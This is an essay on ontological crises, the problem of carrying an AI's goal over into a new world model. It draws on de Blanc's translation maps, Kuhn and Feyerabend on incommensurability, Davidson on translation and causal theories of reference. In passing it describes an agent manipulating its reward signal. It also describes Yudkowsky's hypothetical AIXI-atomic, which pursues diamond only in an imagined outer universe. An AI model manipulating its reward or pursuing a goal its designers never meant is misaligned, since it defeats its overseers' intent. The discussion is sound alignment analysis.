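# Whether incommensurability rules out principled translation of AI goals into new ontologies

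## Changing world models, goals, and the idea of incommensurability

An agent that makes plans needs a model of the world, and every such model has an ontology, which is the set of things, states and properties the agent uses to describe its surroundings. The agent's goal is usually defined in the same terms, so if the agent later replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this an ontological crisis. It matters for any system whose designers fix a goal early and whose understanding of the world then improves.

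Since the 1960s, some philosophers of science have held that the terms of successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no exact translation between them exists. If they are right, and if a change in an AI's world model resembles a change of scientific theory, an AI could end up with a goal that it cannot restate exactly in any terms it still accepts. Some restatements could still be better than others. The implications for AI goals depend on what incommensurability means, and philosophers have used the term in several senses.

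### An agent that learns quantum physics

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The programmers state the goal as a utility function, which gives each state of the ontology a number for how good it is. In this agent's ontology, the motion of atoms determines the temperature, which in turn determines the utility.

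Now someone replaces the classical ontology with a quantum one. In quantum physics, atoms are neither clearly defined objects nor fundamental, and the new ontology may not refer to them. The agent now predicts the world better, but it has lost its way of scoring outcomes and cannot plan until it regains one.

Other examples share this structure. An entry on LessWrong, a forum and wiki where much of the early discussion of AI goals took place, describes programmers who want an AI to make large amounts of diamond. They treat carbon atoms as primitive objects while they build it, and the finished AI then discovers nuclear physics. People can go through something similar. The wiki illustrates an ontological crisis with a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives based on a religious view of life suddenly seem obsolete or even senseless.

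Never changing an agent's ontology would avoid the problem, but De Blanc argues that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. Programmers who assign utilities by hand also need to understand the ontology, and they cannot expect to understand one the agent learned for itself. It is therefore natural to start the agent with a simple ontology that the programmers designed and upgrade it later, which causes the ontological crisis.

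Another option is to state the goal entirely in terms of the agent's percepts, the raw inputs it receives, which stay the same however the agent's theories change. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by trying to maximise the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, one that the agent may try to manipulate. Stating the goal in terms of the world itself, however, raises the problem of how to translate it when the agent's theories change.

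### The translation map

De Blanc gives that problem a compact mathematical form. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The programmers have supplied a utility function on the old states,

U: O₀ → ℝ,

where ℝ is the set of real numbers. What the agent needs is a utility function on the new states. Suppose it can find a translation map

φ: O₁ → O₀,

which takes each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one. Then it can apply φ first and U second. The result, written U∘φ, gives a number to every state of O₁, and that is the translated goal.

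The map goes from the new ontology to the old one. The agent describes its situation in the new terms, finds the corresponding situation in the old ontology, and looks up the value the programmers gave it.

Often a new state will not correspond neatly to a single old one, so de Blanc lets φ be a stochastic function: its output is a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state t is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

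(U∘φ)(t) = Σ φ(s | t) · U(s), summed over the old states s.

Suppose U is 1 when the region is between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 otherwise. If φ sends a quantum state to "20 degrees" with probability 0.7 and to "23 degrees" with probability 0.3, that state has a value of 0.7. When the two ontologies have finitely many states, n₀ old and n₁ new, φ is a table of numbers with n₀ rows and n₁ columns.

Under this scheme, any φ produces a translated goal. Between a new model with five states and an old one with four, even counting only maps that send each new state to a single old state, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 choices, and each yields a well-defined utility function on the new model. Most of them are absurd. For example, a map that sends every quantum state to "20 degrees" makes the agent content with anything. The difficulty is finding a reason to use one φ rather than another. De Blanc proposed a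 method that compares the structure of the two models, but described it as ad hoc and suited only to a certain class of ontologies, and hoped that others would do better.

The scheme also depends on being able to match each new situation, at least probabilistically, to an old one. Arguments for incommensurability give reasons to doubt that this is possible.

### From geometry to the history of science

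The term "incommensurability" comes from Greek mathematics. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into both. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable. To see why, suppose a unit fitted p times into the diagonal and q times into the side. Then p² = 2q² by Pythagoras's theorem. But a square number contains the factor 2 an even number of times, so p² contains it an even number of times and 2q² an odd number. The two can't be equal, so no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both lengths.

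Geometers can easily compare the side and diagonal of a square, even though the two lengths have no common unit. The diagonal is longer, at about 7/5 of the side. The fractions 17/12 and 99/70 are successively closer approximations, and there is always a closer one.

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and Paul Feyerabend, in "Explanation, Reduction and Empiricism", applied the word "incommensurability" to scientific theories. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that both had wanted to show how the meanings of scientific terms, such as "force" and "mass", often change with the theory that contains them. Both had claimed that after such a change nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Kuhn had used the word more broadly than Feyerabend, but thought Feyerabend's claims for the phenomenon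 were "more sweeping than mine".

The word "planet" illustrates incommensurability. In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun and the moon were planets, and the earth was not. For Copernicus the earth was a planet, the sun was a star, and the moon became a new kind of body, a satellite. Astronomers kept the word but applied it to a different set of things, and they redrew the neighbouring categories too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn held that the Copernican statement "Planets orbit the sun" is incoherent in Ptolemaic vocabulary. A Ptolemaic astronomer could not have made it without giving up the old concepts.

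The example extends easily to goals, though neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend was writing about them. An agent built on Ptolemy's astronomy might have the goal of recording the position of every planet each night. After it accepts Copernicus, the word "planet" in its instructions no longer settles whether it should keep tracking the moon, or whether it should start tracking the earth and, if so, relative to what. It should still track Mars and Jupiter, which are planets in both theories.

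Kuhn thought such theories could be compared, though many readers took him to mean the opposite. In a passage that Sankey quotes in *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis*, Kuhn returns to the triangle, whose hypotenuse and side have no common unit but can still be compared as precisely as one likes. On this account, successive theories lack a common language in which both can be stated in full.

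The geometrical analogy is helpful, but it makes the case for translation look stronger than it is. The fractions 7/5, 17/12 and 99/70 all lie on a single scale of length, so a geometer can tell that each is closer to √2 than the last. Someone translating a goal needs a comparable standard of closeness between old states and new ones, and Kuhn's analogy does not supply it.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

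Under the name of incommensurability there are two theses about concepts, and they have very different consequences for a goal.

Strong incommensurability is the thesis that the central concepts of an old theory have no counterpart in the new one and, according to the new theory, apply to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Feyerabend held that if the new theory is true, every concept of the old one has "zero extension". Such a concept applies to nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists before Lavoisier believed burning bodies give off. Feyerabend based this view on a theory of meaning in which a theory's basic principles fix what all its terms mean. One of his 1962 examples was temperature. He considered the concept of temperature in the kinetic theory, which describes moving particles, incommensurable with the concept in the older thermodynamics,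 which did not. De Blanc's agent starts with temperature already tied to the motion of atoms, as if that step were unproblematic, and runs into trouble only at the next step.

Weak incommensurability is the thesis that only a local cluster of interdefined terms resists translation between two theories, which share the rest of their vocabulary. Kuhn later held this view and explained it by how theories sort things into kinds. The shared vocabulary lets people compare the theories. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers classified the heavens differently, but both could predict where a point of light would appear on a given night, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone can compare those predictions directly.

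Scholars dispute whether Kuhn held the weak thesis from the beginning. Sankey's earlier paper *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* describes a change from a broad disparity of methods, observations and concepts in 1962 to a localised failure of translation. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, sides with Kuhn, who said that the local form was the original one, and argues that the examples in the 1962 book make no sense on a global reading. Which thesis is true matters much more for the translation of goals than who held it and when.

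The strong thesis is harder to support with examples. Prelević (2019), in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, argues that Kuhn offered no good case of global incommensurability, and that even the shift from Newton to Einstein was at best a local case, since physicists could appeal to simplicity in choosing between the theories. But Prelević counts theories as globally incommensurable only if they are incommensurable in observation, concepts and method all at once, whereas Feyerabend's thesis concerned concepts. Prelević also allows that Newtonian mass may not exist, as phlogiston does not, which is what the strong thesis would predict for that concept. So the shortage of global examples does not by itself show that every concept in a goal will apply to something.

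Sankey goes further and calls the issue dead, writing that "one wonders what all the fuss was about" if incommensurability means only that exact translation fails within a narrow set of terms. In that case, scientists can still understand both theories, compare their claims about the world and choose rationally between them.

This is persuasive as a verdict on the rationality of science, but it is less helpful to de Blanc's agent, which has already accepted the quantum ontology and has no need to compare it with the classical one. The agent needs a value for each new state, and to get one it has to rely on the inexact translation that Sankey regards as harmless. That is not a problem if the terms of its goal lie in the shared vocabulary, but if they lie in the cluster that resists translation, the weak thesis is enough to cause a crisis.

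### Three possible verdicts

In such a crisis, a goal may have no translation, because nothing in the new ontology counts as the thing the agent valued. It may have many equally good translations, or it may have one that the agent or its designers can defend against the rivals. Strong incommensurability points to the first outcome, at least for a goal that rests on the old theory's central concepts. Weak incommensurability rules out an exact translation of some terms but leaves open whether the inexact ones are all equally good.

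A translation is underdetermined when several candidates meet every stated requirement equally well, whereas a choice between translations is arbitrary when no reason of any kind favours one over another. The temperature agent can illustrate the difference, though this case is not in de Blanc's paper. Suppose the region is in a quantum state where an energy measurement is equally likely to give the value corresponding to 15 degrees or to 25 degrees. The map φ₁ sends this state to "15 degrees" and "25 degrees" with probability one half each, while φ₂ uses the average energy and sends it to "20 degrees". The utility function given above rewards anything from 19 to 21 degrees, so the state is worth 0 under φ₁ and 1 under φ₂.

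Suppose the only stated requirement is that a map give the familiar answer for every state with a sharply defined temperature. Both maps meet this requirement, so the translation is underdetermined, but it is not arbitrary. If the programmers wanted a comfortable room, they have good reason to prefer φ₁, since a measurement would never find the room comfortable. That reason comes from the purpose of the goal, which nobody had written into the requirements.

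A choice would be truly arbitrary if, for example, the old ontology recorded temperature in whole degrees, the new one contained a state at exactly 21.5, and nothing about the programmers' purpose favored rounding up or down. States are disputed cases when acceptable translations disagree in this way about which are better. How much harm they do depends on how common they are and how hard the agent tries to reach them.

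Kuhn's account of how scientists choose between theories is similar. Scientists appeal to accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness. As Sankey explains, Kuhn thought these criteria guide the choice without dictating it, because they can conflict and have no fixed ranking. Two scientists can weigh them differently and both be reasonable.

### Other uses of the word

That account belongs to a debate about *methodological* incommensurability, the claim that rival theories lack shared standards by which to judge them. The debate concerns whether to adopt a new theory, whereas an ontological crisis begins after the agent has adopted one. Disputes about the standards for choosing theories therefore do not bear directly on ontological crises, though the distinction between guiding a choice and dictating it is still useful.

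Moral philosophers also write about incommensurable *values*, which is a different topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the term for cases where neither of two things is better than the other and they are not equally good. Its leading example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because then any slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, which seems wrong. Some writers on AI safety use the term in this sense. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, for instance, McCay asks how to align a system that must trade justice against efficiency when no single metric covers both.

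The person choosing a career fully understands both options but has no scale on which to rank them. The temperature agent has no conflict of values, since its utility function puts every old state on a single numerical scale, but the agent cannot tell where a new state belongs on that scale. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other.

Few authors have applied the philosophy of theory change to the goals of AI systems. De Blanc's paper cites only Hutter's article on AIXI, not Kuhn or Feyerabend. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, comes closer, with an "alignment map" between different subjects' internal representations and a measure of what is lost in the mapping. But Takahashi's subjects are mostly people and communities who see the same events differently, and the aim is to let them work with one another's views without forcing agreement. An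 agent that has replaced its own model no longer believes in one of the two representations. Applying Kuhn or Feyerabend to an AI's goal therefore usually means extrapolating from arguments about what scientists can say to conclusions about what an agent should pursue. De Blanc's closing remarks give a reason to try anyway. Humans face ontological crises too, and an account of how they reinterpret their values might help people build agents that promote those values.

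## The case that a goal cannot be translated at all

Strong incommensurability suggests the bleakest answer to an ontological crisis, which is that the old goal has no translation. Feyerabend gave the fullest argument for strong incommensurability in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*. His best example is a pair of theories that predict exactly the same motion but, he argues, do not share a concept.

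### Impetus and momentum

Medieval physicists agreed with Aristotle that whatever moves needs something to move it. A thrown stone was therefore a puzzle, because nothing seems to push it once it leaves the hand. One answer was that the hand gives the stone an inner force, called impetus, which keeps it moving until the air and the stone's weight use it up. In empty space the impetus would stay constant, and so would the stone's speed.

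This looks like Newton's first law, under which an undisturbed body also moves at constant speed. Impetus even has the same measure as Newtonian momentum, mass times velocity. But Feyerabend argues that the two are different things, since impetus causes the stone's motion and momentum results from it. A Newtonian might try to define impetus as "the force that keeps the stone moving". But by Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so this force is always zero for a stone moving at constant velocity. The Newtonian also cannot leave both concepts as they are and add the hypothesis that impetus is present wherever momentum is, because under Newton's theory, no such force exists.

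Feyerabend makes the same argument about temperature. Thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures by the heat that an ideal reversible engine absorbs at one and gives off at the other, and it requires this ratio to be the same whatever substance the engine uses. Feyerabend maintains that these requirements together imply the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, which has no exceptions. In the kinetic theory the law holds only statistically, because heat fluctuates back and forth between bodies. So no quantity in the kinetic theory meets all the requirements of the old concept, and nothing in nature has a temperature in the old sense.

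A programmer can't avoid the problem by stating a goal in everyday words, because their meanings can also change when theories change. People once used "up" and "down" for absolute directions in space, which is why some of them thought that anyone on the far side of a round earth would fall off. Newton's space has no privileged direction, so a person who accepts it has to redefine the words relative to some centre.

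In all these cases the new theory contradicts the principles that gave the old terms their meaning, so the old concepts are lost along with those principles. In a later formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the conditions for forming concepts in one theory "forbid the formation of the basic concepts of the other".

### The argument applied to goals

Feyerabend was writing about scientific explanation and did not ask what happens to a goal, but his view extends to goals in a few steps:

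1. The terms of an agent's goal get their meaning from the principles of its old theory.
2. The new theory, which the agent now accepts, contradicts those principles.
3. So no term of the new theory means the same as a term of the goal, and according to the new theory the goal's terms apply to nothing.
4. A translation of the goal must preserve either the meaning of its terms or their extension, the set of things to which they apply.
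5. So the goal either has no translation or has one that nothing in the world can satisfy.

The two outcomes in step 5 are different. If the goal has no translation, the agent has no utility function on the new states and cannot rank its options. If nothing satisfies the goal, the agent has a constant utility function. For example, an agent built to maximise impetus would find no impetus in any Newtonian state, so it would value all of them equally.

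The 1962 paper supports both outcomes. It points out that people who deny that unicorns exist use the concept of a unicorn to do so, so a term can be meaningful even if it applies to nothing. Impetus is supposed to be a harder case, because Newton's theory cannot even express the concept. But the paper also says that the concept has "zero denotation" from Newton's point of view, which makes it more like the concept of a unicorn.

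If a term refers to nothing, requiring a translation to preserve its extension rules out very little, because all empty terms have the same extension. A goal of maximising impetus would translate just as well into a goal of maximising phlogiston or unicorns, since each goal assigns the same value to every outcome.

The Human Iterations blog essay *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* reaches a related conclusion about AI. It argues that some utility functions do not map coherently onto the physics of our universe, and that minds with such functions would not work. It claims that humans get through changes of worldview because their goals are loose and many partly independent processes in the brain each adapt to the change in their own way. An AI capable of pioneering science would, it argues, need the same looseness, so a machine devoted to making paperclips would have to drift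 towards other values before it could become dangerous. A well-known thought experiment gives a reason to doubt this conclusion.

### An agent that can think only in atoms

In *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a thought experiment called AIXI-atomic. He asks how to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because its definition seems precise: carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

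AIXI does not solve this problem, because it considers every computer program that might predict its inputs and treats each one as a black box. One of these programs may well contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding where that program represents diamonds.

So Yudkowsky restricts the hypotheses. His agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only programs that simulate universes of classical atoms, roughly as physicists understood them in 1900. A carbon atom is an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. A fixed rule converts simulated light falling on the agent's webcam into predicted webcam data. The agent updates its probabilities on the actual webcam data, then picks the action with the highest expected amount of diamond.

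Now suppose the webcam shows the agent the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. Hypotheses in which the laboratory is simply made of classical atoms predict the wrong results, so they lose almost all their probability. The agent has no hypothesis in which the universe is quantum. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics, so one of the agent's hypotheses is a universe in which an enormous computer of this kind controls what appears on the webcam. The agent would have given this hypothesis a tiny probability at the start, but it is now the simplest one that fits the data.

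The agent now takes everything the webcam shows, including any diamonds, to be patterns in the computer's memory. The only type-6 objects are in the universe that houses the computer, so the agent will act to increase the amount of diamond there. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what that would look like in practice.

He also observes that the agent behaves exactly like one that can believe in quantum universes but is indifferent to what happens in them. A little algebra shows why. Let q be the probability that the second agent gives to quantum universes, and let c be the constant value it puts on all of them. The expected utility of an action a is

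EU(a) = q·c + (1 − q)·E[U | a, atomic universe].

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second term affects the choice, however small 1 − q is. Setting q to zero gives AIXI-atomic without changing the ranking of actions. Both agents care only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms not made of anything smaller.

Suppose 1 − q is one in a million. One action would produce a million tonnes of ordinary diamond and no fundamental diamond. Another would produce a gram of fundamental diamond if the giant computer exists, and no ordinary diamond either way. The agent prefers the second action, because it produces a millionth of a gram of fundamental diamond in expectation and the first produces none.

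The indifferent agent is in the position that step 5 describes. It has accepted quantum physics, under which nothing satisfies its goal. If it were completely certain of quantum physics, it would have no preference between any two actions. If it has any doubt, it chooses its actions entirely for the case in which its old theory was right. Designers therefore cannot assume that an AI will stay inactive when its goal no longer applies to anything.

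AIXI-atomic is also a counterexample to the claim in Human Iterations that a mind with a rigid goal cannot do radical science. Its goal never changes, but it can predict quantum experiments accurately because its preferred hypothesis contains a simulation that produces the predictions. AIXI-atomic has unlimited computing power, and a real system might not have enough to use such a roundabout picture of the world. But that would be a problem of efficiency, which engineers are good at improving.

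It is less clear that the example supports strong incommensurability. Yudkowsky thinks the common-sense answer is for the agent to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and count those. He calls the search for a rule that would do this the utility rebinding problem, and had no candidate formula. A commenter on the page thought the whole difficulty came from writing "diamond" into a hard-coded model of the world. The commenter argued that an agent that had learned what people refer to by a word would revise its beliefs about the referent along with its physics. Either way, the trouble arises because the programmers tied the utility function to fundamental carbon, which quantum physics did not require them to do.

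### Problems with the first two premises

The first premise relies on a particular account of how words refer to things. In *Feyerabend and the Description Theory of Reference*, Sankey (1991) argues that the case for incommensurability assumes a description theory, on which a term refers to whatever fits the description a scientific theory gives of it. If nothing fits the description, the term refers to nothing. Sankey objects that this leaves out ostension, or fixing what a word refers to by pointing.

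Someone who points at a tray of diamonds and says "more of those" has picked out real objects, whether or not atoms have parts. But people could point only at moving stones, not at the impetus supposedly inside them. So the objection doesn't affect the impetus example, but it casts doubt on step 3 for many of the goals people would actually give an AI. *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend* discusses two further replies, a causal theory of reference and Donald Davidson's broader criticism of the idea of an untranslatable language.

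Sankey also objects that the description theory obscures the conflict between rival theories, which is a problem for the second premise. Newton's theory can contradict the impetus theory only if at least some of their terms refer to the same thing. The calculation that makes impetus zero relies on such a shared term, because it assumes that "force" means the same in both theories. Feyerabend noticed this assumption and offered to say "cause" instead. He said that if a critic replied that "cause" had changed its meaning too, that would only confirm that nobody can define impetus in Newton's terms.

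This is fair, but he can no longer say that impetus is zero, because that result needed a shared term. The numbered argument has the same weakness. If the two theories share some vocabulary, the agent may be able to conclude that its goal applies to nothing. If they share none, the goal may be inexpressible in the new theory, but it is hard to see how that theory could contradict the principles behind the goal.

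Feyerabend himself restricts the claim further in *Consolations for the Specialist*, where he says that whether two theories are incommensurable depends on how people interpret them. An instrumentalist, who treats theories as devices for predicting observations in a common language, can compare them without difficulty. A realist, who uses a theory's own concepts to describe everything, down to the shape of a table, does face the problem. AIXI, with its reward channel, is in effect an instrumentalist and has no ontological crisis. So incommensurability threatens goals about the world itself, which are the kind designers most want to be able to give.

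### Assigning a value without preserving a meaning

The fourth premise is the weakest, because an agent can assign a number to each new state without finding a new term that means the same as an old one.

Suppose the temperature agent starts with the older, thermodynamic concept of temperature and then accepts the kinetic theory. It can calculate the average kinetic energy of the molecules in the room, convert the result into degrees, and look up the utility of that temperature. In any ordinary room, the calculated temperature will match the thermometer. Feyerabend would reply, as he does about relativity, that the concepts can differ even when the numbers match, because two different magnitudes can have the same value on their respective scales. He may well be right about the concepts, but the utility function takes only the number as its input.

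He also held that a person may use concepts from incommensurable theories on different occasions, but never in the same argument, because the theories' principles are inconsistent. The translation map φ might seem to break this rule, since it matches new states to old ones. But the agent can use the old states as entries in a table of values without asserting that they exist. Similarly, a court that converts a debt out of an abolished currency uses the old figure to decide what someone owes, without claiming that the currency still circulates.

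Pain is a good test of the premise, because Feyerabend held that mental and physical concepts are incommensurable and hoped that physical ones would eventually replace mental ones. A doctor who accepted the replacement would have to say that pain in the old sense does not exist. By the numbered argument, the doctor's goal of relieving pain would then have no translation, or nothing would satisfy it. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the doctor should stop prescribing painkillers. Some people feel a loss when they learn that everything consists of atoms, and Arbital suggests that this is because their desires respond to a familiar picture of other people rather than a picture of atoms. But the feeling does not show that there is nothing left for them to care about.

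The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that by 1977 Feyerabend was saying that incommensurability meant "deductive disjointedness, and nothing else", so no statement of one theory follows from or contradicts any statement of the other. On that definition, the thesis has little bearing on goals. The programmers supplied the original utility function; they didn't deduce it from classical physics. If nobody can deduce its successor from quantum physics, the successor is in the same position.

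He had always held that incommensurable theories can be tested against each other. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Each particle draws its motion from the heat of the fluid around it, which the strict second law forbids. To show this with thermodynamics alone, an experimenter would have had to follow the particle's exact path, work out how much energy it gained and how much it used against the resistance of the fluid, and measure a matching loss of heat. No available instrument could do this. Instead, Einstein used the kinetic theory to calculate the statistics of the motion, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed his predictions. The kinetic theory prevailed without anyone translating one theory into the other.

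An agent can use a test like Perrin's to choose an ontology, but not to decide what to want afterwards, because a goal makes no predictions. The end of the 1962 paper comes closer to that second question. Feyerabend needs a measure of predictive success that does not depend on meanings, so he imagines a robot with no sense organs and a theory built into it. The theory is a good instrument if, given the initial conditions, the robot behaves just as sentient beings would who have never heard of the theory but have learned their way around. Only the behaviour has to match, though a footnote adds that the robot and the sentient beings must, of course, also have the same motivations.

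An assumption in the footnote contradicts the numbered argument. The robot works from the theory and the beings it is compared with know nothing of it, yet they can apparently want the same things. He does not explain what would make their motivations the same, and a footnote is weak evidence of his view. Still, it is hard to believe he thought no goal could survive a change of concepts.

One of Feyerabend's later examples suggests the same thing. Drawing on the psychologist Jean Piaget, he describes infants who follow an object with their eyes until it disappears and then make no attempt to get it back, even when they easily could. Once they have the concept of a material object, their behaviour changes dramatically. Feyerabend suspects that the earlier and later concepts are incommensurable. Yet a child who now searches for a hidden rattle does not seem to have lost its earlier interest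 in rattles. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because an infant's wants may depend more on sensations and reflexes than on concepts, and an AI with a written utility function may have nothing similar.

None of this determines which map the agent should use. Suppose its goal is to make rods exactly one metre long, and it learned about length from classical physics, where a rod's length does not depend on its speed. In relativity it does, so a rod that is one metre long at rest measures 0.8 metres as it flies past at 60 per cent of the speed of light. One map translates "length" as the rod's length at rest, and another as its length measured from the factory. The maps agree, for all practical purposes, about every rod the programmers ever saw, but disagree about very fast ones. If neither quantity is the classical one, the agent can't choose between the maps by checking which one preserves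 the old meaning of "length".

Wherever the thesis is true, it does prevent an agent from defending its translation as a synonym for the old goal, or as something that follows from the old goal and the new physics. The agent needs some other justification, just as the court needs a rate of exchange. Feyerabend thought that the choice between theories with no content in common may become a matter of taste, though he added that taste is open to argument, as poets show when they revise a line. He was happy for science to work that way. People who give goals to a powerful AI will want firmer reasons than taste for its translation, and his argument does not show that there are none.

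## The case that no world model is beyond translation

Translation may never fail as badly as Feyerabend claimed. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued that nobody can make sense of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts. He added that when translation fails only in part, an interpreter never has to attribute the failure to a difference in concepts rather than beliefs. If he is right, a goal will always have at least one translation into a new ontology, though it may have several.

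A conceptual scheme, in this debate, is a system of categories that gives form to experience. Davidson identified schemes with languages, so that two languages express the same scheme if it is possible to translate each into the other. He was suspicious of the idea of untranslatable schemes from the start, because Kuhn was so good at explaining how scientists thought before a revolution and did it in the language of people who came after. (Kuhn later answered that a historian can learn an old language without being able to translate it.)

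### Total failure of translation

A quick argument against untranslatable languages is that any evidence that nobody could translate an activity would equally be evidence that the activity was not language. Davidson thought this was true, but as stated, the argument merely stipulates that a language must be translatable. So he looked for other grounds for calling something untranslatable a language, and found two proposals in the literature.

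One proposal is that an untranslatable language organises the world, or experience, in its own way. But organising requires several things to organise. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shirts and shoes in it, but would be bewildered if told to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. A language that sorts familiar things, such as lost buttons and stubbed toes, must be a good deal like ours. It may have a predicate that matches none of ours, but we can notice the mismatch only because both languages refer to the same objects.

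The other proposal is that an untranslatable language fits all the possible evidence. Davidson argued that this adds nothing to saying that its sentences are true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable, and he doubted that anyone understands truth well enough, apart from translation, to apply this test. Here he relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to entail, for every sentence s, a statement of the form

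s is true if and only if p,

where p is a translation of s into the language of the theory. For the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss", p is "snow is white". If there is no translation, there is nothing to put in place of p.

One objection, which has a close parallel in AI, is that English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though English speakers could not translate Plutonian. Davidson replied that if a Saturnian appeared to be translating something so alien, people would begin to doubt their own grasp of Saturnian. An AI that upgrades its ontology many times is in a different position, because it can keep every map along the way. If φ₁ takes the second ontology to the first and φ₂ takes the third to the second, then U∘φ₁∘φ₂ assigns a value to every state of the third. The chain can continue indefinitely, so the agent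 will always have some translated goal. Davidson's reply doesn't address the risk that small distortions accumulate until the goal has little to do with U.

He also set aside cases where translation works in only one direction. An ontological crisis may well be one. If the new ontology is richer than the old, φ translates in the harder direction, from new to old. Classical physics, for example, has no state that matches a quantum superposition.

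Davidson concluded that interpreters could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from their own. That may refute a philosophical doctrine, but a machine whose concepts nobody could recognise might still act in the world, and its designers would have just as much reason to worry.

### Partial failure

Interpreters need to know what people believe to work out what their words mean, and vice versa. Davidson imagines a companion who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if the light is good and the view is clear, it is more likely that the companion uses the word "yawl" differently from the interpreter.

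An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. As a first approximation, the interpreter takes each sentence to mean whatever is the case when the speaker holds it true, and then allows for errors that are easy to explain. But in making these allowances, the interpreter can often describe the same speaker as having either a different concept or a different opinion from the interpreter's, and Davidson held that neither evidence nor principle forces a choice.

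What the goal requires of the agent that records the position of every planet depends on whether the change from Ptolemy to Copernicus was one of belief or of concept. If it was a change of belief, "planet" always meant the same thing and the agent was wrong about the sun and the moon, so it should now drop them and find a way to track the earth. If it was a change of concept, the goal still concerns the seven wandering lights that Ptolemy counted, including the sun and the moon. Davidson could leave this open because people can communicate well under either description, but the agent has to choose which bodies to observe.

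So his argument removes the threat of having no translation but raises the problem of having more than one. Applied to goals, charity would favour the map φ that makes most of the agent's old beliefs come out true. This excludes the map that sends every quantum state to "20 degrees", since the agent used to believe, correctly, that some days were colder. But charity does not settle what "length" should mean for the agent that makes metre-long rods, because its old beliefs come out equally close to the truth whether "length" means length at rest or length as measured from the factory.

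Turska (2025), in *Not agreement but understanding*, accepts that interpretation is possible in principle but finds that Davidson explains systematic misunderstandings poorly. Her example is the dispute over whether plants are conscious. The two sides can look at the same data on electrical signals in plants and still disagree because they have different ideas of what consciousness is. More data may not settle the matter. An AI with the goal of protecting conscious beings would face the same question, and could not answer it just by learning more about plants.

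Even an excellent translation may not change what an agent does. AIXI-atomic, for example, models the diamonds on its webcam as patterns in a computer's memory. A charitable interpreter would translate its belief "the memory holds a diamond pattern" as "there is a diamond here", because the agent forms that belief when a diamond is in front of the webcam. Its world model is perfectly translatable in that respect, but the agent is still indifferent to the diamond.

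### Reference that survives a change of theory

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered a different reason to expect continuity. On their causal theory of reference, a word can keep referring to the same thing even if people's descriptions of it change completely. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories* explains that someone first names a thing at a "dubbing", and other people then pick up the name from one another. So people can talk about Einstein even if they are wrong about much of what he did.

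For words such as "water" and "gold", the dubbing involves samples, and the word refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples. Archimedes might have mistaken some other metal for gold if no Greek test could tell them apart. On Putnam's view he would have been wrong, because his word already referred only to gold. *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024) quotes a similar observation from Richard Miller, that medieval scientists could refer to magnets despite being very much mistaken about what magnets are. Kripke went further. He thought that if cats turned out to be demons, people should conclude that cats are not animals rather than that there are no cats.

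This is a direct reply to the premise that a goal's terms get their meaning from the principles of an old theory. If "diamond" refers to the stuff in a tray of samples, the agent can use its best current theory to identify that stuff, then count anything else of the same kind. This gives a reason to count nuclei with six protons, the answer Yudkowsky regarded as common sense. The map φ should send a new state to "contains diamond" if the state contains what the samples contained.

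An agent will reason this way only if its designers build it to. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, point out that the causal theory is true of human languages partly because of human habits, such as deferring to experts. The theory would be false of a language spoken by people with other habits. It is also false of AIXI-atomic, because the description of carbon in its utility function determines what it counts as carbon, regardless of what samples of diamond turn out to be made of.

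Theoretical terms are harder, because nobody can point to an electron. Physicists can use "electron" for whatever is responsible for certain effects in their instruments, and the word may then keep its referent even after they stop thinking of electrons as tiny balls. But reference now depends partly on a description, "whatever is responsible for these effects", and descriptions can be false. Reinikainen defends a purely causal theory for observable kinds such as elephants, gold and water, but does not extend it to highly theoretical terms like "electron".

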